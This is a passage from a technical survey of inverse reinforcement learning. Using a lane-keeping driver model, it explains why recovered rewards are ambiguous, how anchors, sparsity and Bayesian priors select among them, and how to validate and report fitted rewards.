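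Cao and colleagues prove this for linear-quadratic problems in general. When the noise has constant size and the next state is $ax+bu$, a state-only reward exists only if the gain is exactly $a/b$, and then it is unique. In the lane model that gain is 1, or 2 with halved steering. If the action is a sideways speed and the driver chooses it ten times a second, the gain has to be 10, so a driver one metre off centre would move back at 10 metres per second, which no one does.

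When acceleration is the action, a state-only reward cannot penalize it to account for comfort. The observer could make acceleration part of the state by modeling the driver as controlling jerk, but the reward then cannot penalize jerk, so the model driver jumps at once to whatever acceleration is best.

Another workaround is to store the last action as part of the state and penalise it one step later. In the lane model, the state becomes the offset together with the last steering action. But the current offset minus the last action is the previous offset, so two states are linked only if they share a previous offset. The states are no longer all linked, and the ambiguity between $r_{\text{habit}}$ and $r_{\text{centre}}$ returns with a one-step delay.

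At least the observer can test this assumption. For a finite system, Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward explains the policy exactly when some $v$ satisfies

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(u|x)}{\pi(u_0|x)} = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[v(x')\,|\,u]-\mathbb{E}[v(x')\,|\,u_0]\big)$$

for every state and action, where $u_0$ is any fixed action. With 10 states and 5 actions, this gives 40 equations for 10 unknowns, so most policies fail. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution in that case, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible, in a certain sense. Adversarial training doesn't run this test. It returns a $g$ whether or not a state-only reward exists.

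### Anchors

Econometricians who study sequences of choices face the same ambiguity and usually resolve it with an anchor, an action in each state whose reward they take as known. In John Rust's well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification. Kang gives the procedure, which goes back to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Let $a_x$ be the anchor action in state $x$. The softmax formula at the anchor gives

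$$V(x) = r(x,a_x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')\,|\,a_x]-\lambda\log\pi(a_x|x).$$

The only unknown in this equation is $V$. If the reward is bounded and there are finitely many actions, the equation has exactly one bounded solution because $\gamma<1$. The policy determines the reward up to the value function, so solving for $V$ also gives the reward of every other action. The method doesn't need a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics or linked states.

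Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate. The policy leaves one number per state undetermined, and the anchors set it, so some reward fits the policy whatever the anchors are. Anchors therefore don't rule out any behaviour, which also means that observing behaviour can't reveal a wrong anchor. The error appears when the observer uses the reward in a new setting.

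Take an anchor that sounds harmless for the lane driver: holding the wheel straight earns zero at every offset. Up to constants, the equation for the value function becomes

$$V(x) = 0.9\,V(x)+0.25x^2,$$

so $V(x)=2.5x^2$. This corresponds to $p=-2.5$, and the reward is

$$r_{-2.5} = -3.25u^2-5.5xu .$$

Under this reward, the driver likes steering towards the centre, and so also likes being off centre, because that makes such steering possible. The reward fits the recorded driving perfectly.

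Now halve the effect of steering, so that the next offset is $x+0.5u$, and let the new value function be $Wx^2$ plus a constant. The value of steering by $u$ is, up to a constant,

$$-3.25u^2-5.5xu+0.9W(x+0.5u)^2 .$$

Maximising over $u$ and setting the result equal to $Wx^2$ gives $0.9W^2-11.2W+30.25=0$. Planning over longer and longer horizons approaches the smaller root, $W\approx3.96$, for which the average steering is $-0.41x$. The anchored reward therefore predicts that the driver will steer less when the steering gets weaker. If the driver's true reward is $r_{\text{centre}}$, the real gain in the weaker car is 0.56, and the driver actually steers more.

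The correct anchor is $-0.306x^2$, the penalty that $r_{\text{centre}}$ gives for holding the wheel straight while off centre. But an observer who knew that penalty would already know how much the driver minds being off centre.

Rawat and Rust mention a more general condition from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in which some known policy has an average reward of zero in every state. An anchor with zero reward is the case where the known policy always takes the anchor action. For the lane driver, a known policy with gain $k$ and constant scatter gives

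$$p = -\frac{(0.5-k)^2}{1-0.9(1-k)^2},$$

again up to constants. At $k=0$ this is $-2.5$, as before. At $k=0.5$, where the known policy is the driver's own, it is 0, and the observer recovers $r_{\text{habit}}$. For any $k$ between 0 and 2, i.e. any policy that brings the car back to the centre, $p$ is zero or negative. A driver who can follow a policy that loses nothing anywhere has no reason to dislike any offset, so a condition of this kind can never recover $r_{\text{centre}}$.

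Anchors are most convincing when an action ends the problem. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, so zero is a reasonable reward for quitting. Lee and colleagues combined this anchor with adversarial IRL, which let them estimate rewards that depend on the action. Motorway driving has no comparable anchor. Leaving at the next exit ends the motorway drive, but its reward depends on where the driver was going.

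### Few changes and few features

The observer may instead assume that the reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply two versions of this assumption to rewards that change during a drive of known length. These rewards are more ambiguous because the observer can choose a new value function for every time step.

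The first version looks for a reward that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm starts at the end of the drive and works backwards, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward explains the policy throughout it. When no constant reward does, the algorithm records a change and starts a new stretch. Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes, but not that the true reward has the fewest changes or that only one reward achieves the minimum.

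They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five random changes in the reward. The algorithm found all five changes at the right times when given the exact policy, and also when given 8 million recorded trajectories. It found 3.5 changes on average with 1 million trajectories and only 1.1 with 200,000. The method allows for sampling error in the policy, and with less data, a reward with fewer changes more often lies within that error. The scores measure only when the reward changed, not whether the recovered rewards equal the true ones.

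This prior can go wrong if the observer mistakes the end of a steady recording for the end of the driver's horizon. In the lane example, $r_{\text{habit}}$ then fits with the same reward at every step, while $r_{\text{centre}}$ would need a different reward at the last step. An observer using this prior will therefore favour $r_{\text{habit}}$, whatever the driver wants.

The second version assumes that the reward at each time is a weighted sum of a few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. If the rewards at successive times are the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the singular values instead. In their test, the agent's desire to be at home or at a water source changed over time, and the method recovered both features. They then moved the agent to grids with blocked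 moves or sticky squares. The recovered reward predicted the agent's behaviour there almost as well as the true reward, with a log-likelihood lower by 0.002 and 0.02. The log-likelihoods for two other methods were between 0.06 and 0.11 lower than for the true reward. This is good evidence that the assumption helps when it is true, as it was here by construction.

As with the assumption of a diagonal cost, the reward that a sparsity prior selects for the lane driver depends on the features the observer starts with. Sparsity seems to work well with the terms $x^2$, $xu$ and $u^2$. The sum of the absolute coefficients of $r_p$ is smallest at $p=0.556$, where it is 0.81, so the prior selects $r_{\text{centre}}$. If the observer adds the feature $(u+0.5x)^2$, which measures departures from a habitual steering rule, a single term explains all the driving, and a prior for the fewest terms selects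 $r_{\text{habit}}$. The sum of absolute weights still favours $r_{\text{centre}}$, since the weight on the new feature is 1. But if the observer records that feature in units that double its values, the weight falls to 0.5 and this sum also favours $r_{\text{habit}}$.

### Picking one reward without identifying it

Some methods make no claim about the expert and only use a rule to choose one reward from those that fit. The oldest such rule is maximum margin, Ng and Russell's heuristic, which chooses the reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives as sharply as possible. A later version by Ratliff and colleagues requires a larger margin over behaviour that differs more from the expert's. Rawat and Rust report Ziebart and colleagues' objection that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, so they may not score higher than every alternative.

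Potential shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the margin between any two actions is the same for every $p$. The method therefore can't use the margin to choose among these rewards, and its choice depends on whatever limit it puts on the size of the reward.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expert's policy from a recording and then select one of the compatible rewards by least squares, weighting states and actions by how often the expert visits them. They prove bounds on the distance between the estimate and the selected reward for a given amount of data. They also say that the least-squares step does not remove the ambiguity about which compatible reward the expert has. More data therefore brings the estimate closer to the selected reward, which may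 not be the expert's.

A simple rule of this type is to choose the fitting reward with the smallest mean square over the recorded driving. For the lane driver, the offset has variance $2/3$ in the long run. Let $e=u+0.5x$ be the random part of the steering, with variance 0.5. Then

$$r_p = -e^2+p\,w, \qquad w = 0.9(x+u)^2-x^2,$$

plus a free constant, so the rule minimises the variance of $r_p$. The covariance of $e^2$ and $w$ is 0.45 and the variance of $w$ is 1.209, which gives $p=0.45/1.209\approx0.37$. This reward lies between $r_{\text{habit}}$ and $r_{\text{centre}}$, and nothing about the driver suggests it in particular.

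Lazzati and Metelli proposed in 2025 to use the average of all the rewards that fit, or the reward centroid. An average is a sensible compromise if the observer has no reason to prefer any of them, but it needs a bounded set. In the lane example $p$ has an upper limit and no lower one, so the observer has to supply the lower limit. If offsets can only be bad, $p$ runs from 0 to 0.86 and averages 0.43. If the observer allows everything down to the zero anchor at $-2.5$, the average is $-0.82$, and the driver appears to like being off centre. (Shehab and colleagues cite another proposal by Lazzati and Metelli, which chooses the best reward for a given application and may choose one that doesn't fit the behaviour at all.)

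The table gives the predictions of each rule for the car with halved steering.

| Rule | $p$ | Gain | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for holding the wheel straight | −2.5 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Average reward, $p$ from −2.5 to 0.86 | −0.82 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Zero average reward under the driver's own policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smallest mean square | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Average reward, $p$ from 0 to 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
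| Smallest sum of absolute coefficients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

All six rewards predict a gain of 0.50 and a variance of 0.50 in the original car.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian observer keeps all the rewards and gives each a probability. Rawat and Rust describe the first such method, by Ramachandran and Amir (2007). It starts with a prior distribution over rewards, multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions under each reward, and draws samples from the resulting posterior. The driver in this model chooses actions by a softmax but values the future as if all their later actions would be optimal. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours sparse rewards.

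The posterior doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Split the unknowns into $\alpha$, the combinations of weights that affect the driving, and $\beta$, those that do not. The probability of the data depends only on $\alpha$, so

$$P(\alpha,\beta\,|\,\text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\text{data}\,|\,\alpha)\,P(\alpha)\,P(\beta\,|\,\alpha).$$

The last factor comes from the prior and does not depend on the data. However long the recording is, our beliefs about $\beta$ given $\alpha$ remain the same as in the prior.

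For the car with acceleration control, $\beta$ is the weight $q_{12}$ on position error times speed error. If the prior gives $q_{12}$ a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other weights, it is still 0.5 after a thousand hours of driving. A prior that links the weights can lead to a narrower posterior. For example, if the prior is uniform over all costs that are never negative, then learning that $q_1=1$ and $q_2=2$ (with an effort weight of 1) confines $q_{12}$ to the range from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$. The posterior narrows only because the observer chose a prior that excludes costs that can be negative.

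The observer can use the remaining width of the posterior to work out how uncertain each prediction is. If the prior for the lane driver is uniform in $p$ from 0 to 0.86, so is the posterior. In the car with halved steering, the predicted gain then ranges from 0.50 to 0.62 and the variance from 0.50 to 0.95. The observer can therefore be fairly certain of the gain despite the ambiguity, but not of the variance.

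Reading the posterior one weight at a time can be misleading. In the jerk model, a driver's gain of $(1,3,3)$ implies that $q_v-c=3$, where $q_v$ is the weight on squared speed error and $c$ is the weight on position error times acceleration. Suppose the two weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, ignoring the requirement that costs be nonnegative, and the data give the difference to within 0.1. The standard deviation of $q_v$ then falls from 10 to 7.1, even though the data constrain only the difference and the standard deviation of the sum $q_v+c$ stays at 14.1.

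Drawing samples is slow for large models, so many Bayesian methods are variational, meaning they replace the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. A common choice of family treats the weights as independent, which greatly understates the uncertainty here under the usual measure of closeness. The exact posterior is a long, thin ridge along the line $q_v-c=3$. An independent approximation can't tilt to follow the ridge, so it shrinks until it fits inside. It gives $q_v=1.5$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, while an approximation that allows correlations between the weights would give the correct standard deviation of 7.1.

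## Checking a recovered reward before relying on it

The identifiability results assume that the observer knows how the driver turns a reward into behaviour, including the driver's discount factor and beliefs about the car, and how mistakes arise. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the observer can often still find a reward that reproduces the recording exactly, so a good fit is weak evidence that they are right.

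Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes in the assumed model of the expert matter when there are finitely many states and actions. They treat the assumed model and the expert's real behaviour as two functions that each turn a reward into a policy. The observer sees a policy that the real function produced, and looks for a reward that the assumed function maps to the same policy. A mistake is harmless if every reward found this way is equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order.

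### Harmless and harmful mistakes

For an entropy-regularised expert, the only mistake that always preserves the ranking of policies is a wrong temperature, which merely rescales the recovered reward. The same is true of the softmax driver in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, who values the future as if all later actions would be optimal.

If the observer assumes the same softmax rule but needs only the right optimal policies, many more mistakes about the driver are harmless. The real driver may follow any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely. Suppose a driver takes the better of two actions 90% of the time, however much is at stake. At an assumed temperature of 1, the observer infers a difference in value of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ for every choice, so failing to signal looks as bad as hitting the car ahead. The recovered reward has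 the right optimal policy, but we can't use it to tell which of two imperfect policies is worse.

If an observer assumes that the expert is a perfect optimiser, any change in the set of actions the expert uses implies a different set of optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if the policy varies continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies in the opposite order. Their proof uses a tiny reward and its negative, which both produce almost uniformly random behaviour, so the result is less worrying for a driver with a clear tendency.

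### A wrong discount factor

Any error in the discount factor, however small, can change even the optimal policies, unless the actions have no effect on the next state. A version of Skalse and Abate's three-state example shows why.

A driver at a junction can stay on the main road, for a reward of 0, or take a side road, which gives a reward of $b$ at the first step and $c$ at the second. Both lead to the destination, where the problem ends. With discount factor $\gamma$, the side road is better by

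$$b + \gamma c .$$

Let the true values be $b=-8$, $c=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The side road is then better by 1, and at temperature 1 the driver takes it 73% of the time.

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 looks for rewards with $b+0.95c=1$. Two of them, $(b,c)=(-8.5,\,10)$ and $(-27.5,\,30)$, differ by potential shaping with $v=20$ on the side road, and both reproduce the 73% exactly. With the driver's real discount factor, though, the first makes the side road better by 0.5 and the second makes it worse by 0.5. In general, the side road's advantage becomes $1-0.05c$, so the order reverses whenever $c$ exceeds 20, and the recording doesn't limit $c$.

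If the assumed discount factor were wrong by only 0.001, $c$ would have to exceed 1,000. The theorem concerns the worst reward that fits, and an estimator that prefers small weights would probably not return it. In the lane example with next offset $x+u$, assuming a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 gave the reward $-0.75x^2-0.5u^2$. To see what it predicts at the true discount factor, write the value as $-Px^2$ plus a constant. Then

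$$K=\frac{1.8P}{1+1.8P}, \qquad P=0.75+0.5K,$$

which gives a gain of 0.66 instead of 0.50. The predicted driver corrects too strongly but still steers towards the centre.

People may not have a single discount factor. Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes consistent planning assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. Once the person does it, the model fits the whole history as random noise. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to the person not caring. Anyone inferring rewards from drivers should therefore be suspicious if the fitted temperature jumps when new data arrive.

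### Wrong dynamics and mistaken beliefs

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong dynamics, in a setting where the reward may depend on the next state. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid who tries to go right lands with equal probability on the square to the right or on one of the two squares diagonally beyond it. The average reward is 1 if every landing square gives 1, and also if the square directly to the right gives $-1$ and each diagonal gives 2. On a grid without slipping, the agent always lands on the square directly to the right, so the first reward encourages the move and the second discourages it.

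Even an observer who knows the car perfectly can make this kind of mistake, because the driver plans with the dynamics the driver believes in. Suppose the steering has lost half its effect and the driver, whose reward is $r_{\text{centre}}$, has not noticed. The driver still steers with a gain of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. An observer who uses the real dynamics, $x+0.5u$, gets the family

$$-(u+0.5x)^2+s\,(-0.1x^2+0.9xu+0.225u^2).$$

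The cross term vanishes at $s=1.11$, which leaves $-0.361x^2-0.75u^2$. The inferred ratio of the offset weight to the steering weight is 0.48, while the true ratio is 0.61. Although the fit is perfect, the observer has mistaken part of the driver's ignorance for less concern about the offset relative to steering.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate such beliefs from behaviour. They record people performing tasks whose rewards are known, and look for the dynamics that make the recorded actions most probable. One task isn't enough, since a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything the person does.

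In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy and colleagues studied twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The dynamics that best explained the players' actions were slower than the real game's, with weaker forces. The researchers then built an assistant that replaced each input with the action whose real effect best matched what the player seemed to expect. According to the paper's appendix, players landed more often and crashed less often with this help, over 45 rounds in each condition ($p<0.0001$ for both). Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

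This is good evidence that the fitted dynamics were useful, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assistant also reduced the average speed by 30%, which gave the players more time to react. Players who understood the physics but reacted slowly might have produced a similar fit.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated users, not on the players. These users moved on a 7-by-7 grid and were wrong about what their buttons did. Standard IRL failed to learn useful rewards with the real dynamics but learned accurate ones with the users' estimated beliefs about the dynamics. Estimating beliefs and rewards together from the same behaviour worked much less well. An observer of drivers could therefore estimate a driver's beliefs from drives with a known purpose, such as stopping at a marked line, before inferring rewards.

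Another of their simulated users ignored inertia, acting as if the controls set speed directly, and kept swinging past the target. For a driver who does this with a position gain of 0.5 and no speed gain, the earlier formula gives a weight of $0^2-2\times0.5=-1$ on squared speed error, so the observer would conclude that the driver prefers larger speed errors.

### What the sensors did not record

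A driver may also know things that the observer doesn't. Steinhardt and Evans give the opposite case, in which a person walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. An observer who assumes the person knew will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

Now take a driver who brakes for cyclists on a stretch of road where the sensors record only cars. Suppose a cyclist is present in 10% of the recorded moments. The driver brakes 95% of the time when there is a cyclist and 1% of the time otherwise. The observer, who can't distinguish these moments, sees braking in

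$$0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.01=10.4\%$$

of them. At temperature 1, and ignoring later consequences, the inferred value of braking relative to holding speed is $\log(0.104/0.896)\approx-2.2$. The correct value without a cyclist is $\log(0.01/0.99)\approx-4.6$. The observer therefore underestimates by half how much the driver minds needless braking, and predicts it ten times too often on a road without cyclists.

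When and where unexpected actions occur can reveal an error in the model. If the model were right, unexpected braking would be scattered at random through the recording. Braking for a cyclist lasts several seconds and may recur at the same places, so the observer should plot the least probable actions by time and location, and watch any available video of them.

Recordings can also miss long-term plans. A driver may move into a slow lane two kilometres before an exit, while the recording covers only a few hundred metres. Most traffic recordings are short snapshots of many people. Steinhardt and Evans point out that such data are common and make it hard to tell whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan.

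### A driver model that crashed

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested how cars drive when controlled by recovered rewards. They rebuilt an IRL model that an earlier self-driving controller had used to predict other drivers. The model's reward has four features: the squared difference from a desired speed, closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road edge, and closeness to other cars.

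The data came from drone recordings of German motorways and contained 5,581 single lane changes to the left. Siebinga and colleagues fitted separate weights to each one with Levine and Koltun's method, which failed to converge for 2,302 of them. They then put each of the 3,279 fitted driver models back into its original scene and gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars.

| Outcome | Fitted drivers | Human drivers |
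|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% | 100% |
| Hit another car | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

Even the fitted drivers that changed lane left less time before a collision than humans did. Their inverse time to collision (the closing speed divided by the gap) averaged 0.47 per second at the moment of the lane change, compared with 0.19 for the humans.

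Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the fixed shape of the feature that penalises closeness to other cars. A person who moves into a gap in the next lane enters the penalised area, and only a low weight on the feature can explain that lane change. With that weight, the fitted driver stays in its lane and runs into the car in front.

Siebinga and colleagues blame the features, so they expect that more data would help only slightly. But two other choices could also have contributed. The first is the planning horizon of 0.2 seconds. At the largest sideways acceleration they allowed, 1.63 m/s², a car starting with no sideways speed moves only about 3 centimetres in that time. A driver who joins a slow left lane to overtake a lorry further ahead gains nothing within 0.2 seconds. The second is a change in the dynamics. The fit treated drivers as setting their speed directly,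 but in testing the fitted drivers controlled acceleration. Siebinga and colleagues did not test a longer horizon, so we don't know how much each choice contributed.

Many driving studies score a fitted driver by its average distance from the recorded path, but this score can hide such failures. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a car can hit another in the next lane while deviating only slightly sideways from the path the human took. They did not calculate these distances for their own fitted drivers, so the study doesn't show how well the crashing drivers would have scored.

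### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two rewards weight by weight can be misleading because equivalent rewards can have very different weights. Rewards with similar weights can also have opposite optimal policies, for example when the weights are tiny and opposite in sign. Skalse and Abate define a family of distances that remove the effects of shaping and scale before comparing rewards.

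One version starts with any fixed policy $\mu$. Let $V^\mu$ be the value of following $\mu$ under the reward $r$, and define

$$c(r)(x,u)=r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(x')]-V^\mu(x).$$

This is how much better it is to take action $u$ once and then follow $\mu$ than to follow $\mu$ from the start. Adding $v(x)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(x')]$ to the reward raises $V^\mu(x)$ by $v(x)$, so the shaping term cancels. The distance between two rewards is then

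$$d(r_1,r_2)=\frac12\left\|\frac{c(r_1)}{\|c(r_1)\|}-\frac{c(r_2)}{\|c(r_2)\|}\right\| ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all states and actions. (If $c(r)$ is zero everywhere, it stays zero.) The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Up to constant factors, it bounds from above and below the worst loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

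For the two rewards from the junction, let $\mu$ be the policy of staying on the main road. Then $c(r)$ is zero except for entering the side road, where it is $b+\gamma c$. At a discount factor of 0.95, this value is 1 for both rewards, so their distance is 0. At 0.9, it is 0.5 for one and $-0.5$ for the other. Dividing each by its length gives 1 and $-1$, so the distance is 1, the largest possible.

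The observer should therefore calculate the distance with the dynamics and discount factor of the setting where the reward will be used. For a continuous state, this requires choosing a grid or a sample of states, and the result depends on that choice. On real recordings the true reward is unknown, so the observer can only compare fits with each other, such as fits to two halves of the data, and these can agree perfectly even when they share a wrong assumption.

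### Refitting simulated drivers

The observer can test the estimator in simulation, where the true reward is known. The observer picks a true reward similar to the recovered one, simulates as many drives as in the real data, with the same starting states and measurement noise, and runs the same estimator on them. The distance above then measures the error. Reddy and colleagues instead measured how much true reward a policy earns when it optimises the recovered reward.

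The reward chosen for the simulated driver should give nonzero weights to terms that the observer hopes to rule out. If the driver has no weight on the product of position error and speed error, for example, an estimator that always returns zero for that weight will look accurate.

If the estimator can't recover the reward of a simulated driver who follows its assumptions, there is no reason to trust it on a real one. Success shows only that the data and code are adequate if those assumptions hold. The observer should therefore also simulate drivers who break them, for example by reacting late, discounting differently or misjudging the brakes. The driver who hadn't noticed the weak steering is one example, and that mistake led the estimator to recover a ratio of 0.48 instead of 0.61. These simulations show how much a mistake affects the estimate, but they can't show which mistakes real drivers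 make.

### Predicting a different car or road

A stronger test is to fit the reward in one car and predict the same driver's behaviour in another without refitting. The observer should let the model control the car, count its manoeuvres and collisions, and then compare the safety margins for each manoeuvre separately, as Siebinga and colleagues did. A policy copied from the first car is a useful baseline, because the reward adds nothing if it predicts no better than that policy.

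The test needs enough data to tell the candidate rewards apart. With halved steering, $r_{\text{habit}}$ predicts a gain of 0.50 and a variance of 0.50, while $r_{\text{centre}}$ predicts 0.56 and 0.72. If $r_{\text{centre}}$ is right, the standard error of the variance after $n$ steps is about $0.72\sqrt{2/n}$, so the difference in variance reaches two standard errors after about 90 steps. The standard error of the gain is about $\sqrt{0.72/(0.37\,n)}$, where 0.37 is the long-run variance of the offset, so the difference in gain takes about 2,100 steps to reach two standard errors. Comparing variances takes fewer steps, but it assumes that the driver's scatter follows the softmax rule at an unchanged temperature.

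When the prediction fails, at least one assumption is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The driver's preferences may differ from those inferred, or the driver may not yet be used to the new car. A successful prediction supports the reward only for similar changes.

### Reporting a range

The observer should publish every set of weights that fits about as well as the best one, and repeat the fit under each plausible set of assumptions. In the continuous-time lane model, $q/\rho=K^2+\beta K$. If the gain $K$ is within 10% of 1 and the discount rate $\beta$ is between 0 and 0.5 per second, the ratio lies between 0.81 and 1.76. The time-step refits and singular values from earlier sections help find the directions in which the range is widest.

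The predictions need a range too, because widely different weights can produce similar behaviour. Without discounting, for example, the weight on the product of position error and speed error does not affect the predictions for a heavier car. If a driver is predicted to brake in time under every reward in the range, the observer can rely on that prediction more than on any single weight. But the range covers only the alternatives that the observer thought to include. If the driver was braking for cyclists that the sensors missed, the right reward may lie outside the range.
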